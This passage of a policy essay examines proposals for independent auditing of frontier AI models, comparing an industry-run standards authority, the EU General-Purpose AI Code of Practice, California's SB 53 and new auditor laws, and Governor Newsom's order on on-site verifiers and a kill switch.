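Hassabis proposed a board with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but did not say how many seats each group should have. Two independent members on a board of 15 could voice their objections and still lose every vote. FINRA's rules avoid this by giving public governors a majority.

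The working group had reportedly considered well-known people for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached all of them. They included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, were possible scientific advisers. All four would know how to question a company, but none was reported as representing people whom AI might harm, such as workers or the parents of children who use chatbots.

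Barnes's possible role also shows how small the field is. If the authority began to license auditors, METR would presumably need a certificate, so she could end up advising the body that judged her own organisation.

Certification could make auditors more dependent on the companies they audit. At present, an auditor who angers one company may lose that company's work. If the companies controlled the authority that issued certificates, an auditor who angered one of them could lose work from all of them. A good certificate would also help auditors, because a company would find it harder to dismiss a damaging report as the work of amateurs. Auditors' independence would depend largely on whether the authority had to give public reasons for refusing or withdrawing a certificate, and whether auditors could appeal to someone the companies don't pay.

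### Rivals, open models and antitrust law

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Even a fair test can favour a large company, because it can spread the cost of preparing over more customers.

A rule requiring developers to fix every serious fault after release would be easy for Google to follow with a model on its own servers, but close to impossible for developers of open models to follow with downloaded copies. According to Li Jia, the working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of assessments, though they could come under the standards later. Those left out would avoid some early costs but might have no part in writing the rules that eventually applied to them.

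Hassabis answers that only models above the capability threshold would need testing, so start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. He also wanted open-source developers on the board. This meets part of Gomez's objection, if the founders keep the promise and do not set the threshold to suit themselves.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days before the details of the authority emerged, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

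The suit is about the slowdown, not the authority, but it shows which of the authority's possible tasks would be riskiest. Competitors can usually defend an agreement on how to test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but an agreement on how fast to develop new models directly limits competition. Hassabis suggested that the standards body might coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

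Government supervision would have helped the companies here. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court let a securities dealer sue after the exchange cut off his telephone links to its members without a hearing. No government agency could review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court rejected a suit over fixed commissions because the SEC actively supervised them. An unsupervised AI authority that shut out a rival would look more like the exchange in *Silver*. Its founders therefore have a selfish reason to publish their criteria, explain their decisions and hear appeals, which would also make the authority fairer.

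### Europe's code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

The code's safety chapter covers what the Act calls systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of an AI system. A company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for these risks, in addition to its own tests. It must give them enough access, information and time to do the job. There are two exceptions:

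1. The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the code's assessment.
2. The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating every test after a small update would waste the time of scarce experts, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But the company first judges whether each exception applies, and it could make the second easier to use by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse. The European AI Office provides a check on this because it receives a report on each model, and the company must explain why if no outsider tested the model.

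After a model's release, the code also requires companies to give some evaluators free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and forbids retaliation against those who test and publish responsibly. Researchers at New York University had no such protection when Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist order.

A bad result does not automatically stop a release, but the company must take it into account. If the company finds the danger unacceptable, it must reduce the risk or hold the model back. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. For a company the size of Google, 3 percent would be billions of euros.

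### What California requires now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators were involved.

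A company can comply by truthfully reporting that no outside reviewers were involved. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill shortly before they passed it. However, the law does require a large developer to follow its own framework, and it prohibits materially false statements about its compliance. If a developer promised in its framework to get an outside review of every model and then skipped one, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That risk also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

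In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets criteria for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From 2029 anyone who conducts an audit covered by the laws must register first. The laws cover assessments of the controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

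OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California's rules might conflict with national and international standards that were still developing. The risk of conflict will grow if the companies' authority also starts certifying auditors. The state could certify an auditor that the industry authority does not, and companies might then choose whichever list of auditors suited them.

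### Verifiers inside the companies

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that could lead to much stronger ones. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward work on the verification organisations to May 2027 and on the auditor registry to December 2027. It also told a state agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether California should change its AI safety laws in four ways:

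- require every large frontier developer to have designated verification organisations on its premises for periodic audits
- have outsiders verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with repeated checks that it works
- widen the definition of incidents that companies must report, so that it includes more cases in which they lose control of an AI system

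The order itself does not place anyone inside a company. The second idea would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company describe its own safety work without anyone checking it. The fourth idea responds to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only when it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) introduces the four advisers Newsom chose. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford are professors who work on technology and how to govern it. Jason Goldman was an early product leader at Google and Twitter and later the White House's first chief digital officer. None was announced as representing an AI developer. But they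 had less than eight weeks between their appointment and the deadline, and the governor could reject their advice, just as a company can reject its advisory board's.

Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. One would let state officials order an immediate emergency shutdown of an AI system they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations do not bind companies, and most of the important changes would need a new law.

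The table sets out the terms on which outsiders would work under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Who sees the findings | What can follow a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned authority | Unknown, but it would certify auditors | Mostly industry | Unknown | Unknown |
| Europe's code | The company | Normally the company | The AI Office, and the public may get a summary | The company must deal with an unacceptable risk, and the Commission can intervene |
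| SB 53 | The company, if it wants a reviewer | Not specified | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | No automatic consequence |
| Verifiers under Newsom's order | Not specified, but the state would designate who qualifies | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though officials might gain the power to order a shutdown |

California could still let each company choose a verifier from the state's list. The company would then have to admit one, but it could pick whichever one seemed most lenient. The state could prevent this by assigning and paying the verifiers itself, much as in the Gujarat experiment.

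A legal right to on-site access would also be stronger than the access OpenAI has promised its embedded assessors, which depends on agreements with the company. A verifier with a legal mandate could return even after writing a report the company disliked. It would still need clear rules on which systems it could examine, how deeply it could examine them (the AI Assurance Levels offer one scale), and which employees it could interview in private.

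Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide whether any of this becomes law. The companies can lobby them in the meantime. If the industry's authority is running by then, its founders can cite it as proof that auditors already have standards to apply, and legislators will have to ask whether any company has yet been punished for failing to meet them.
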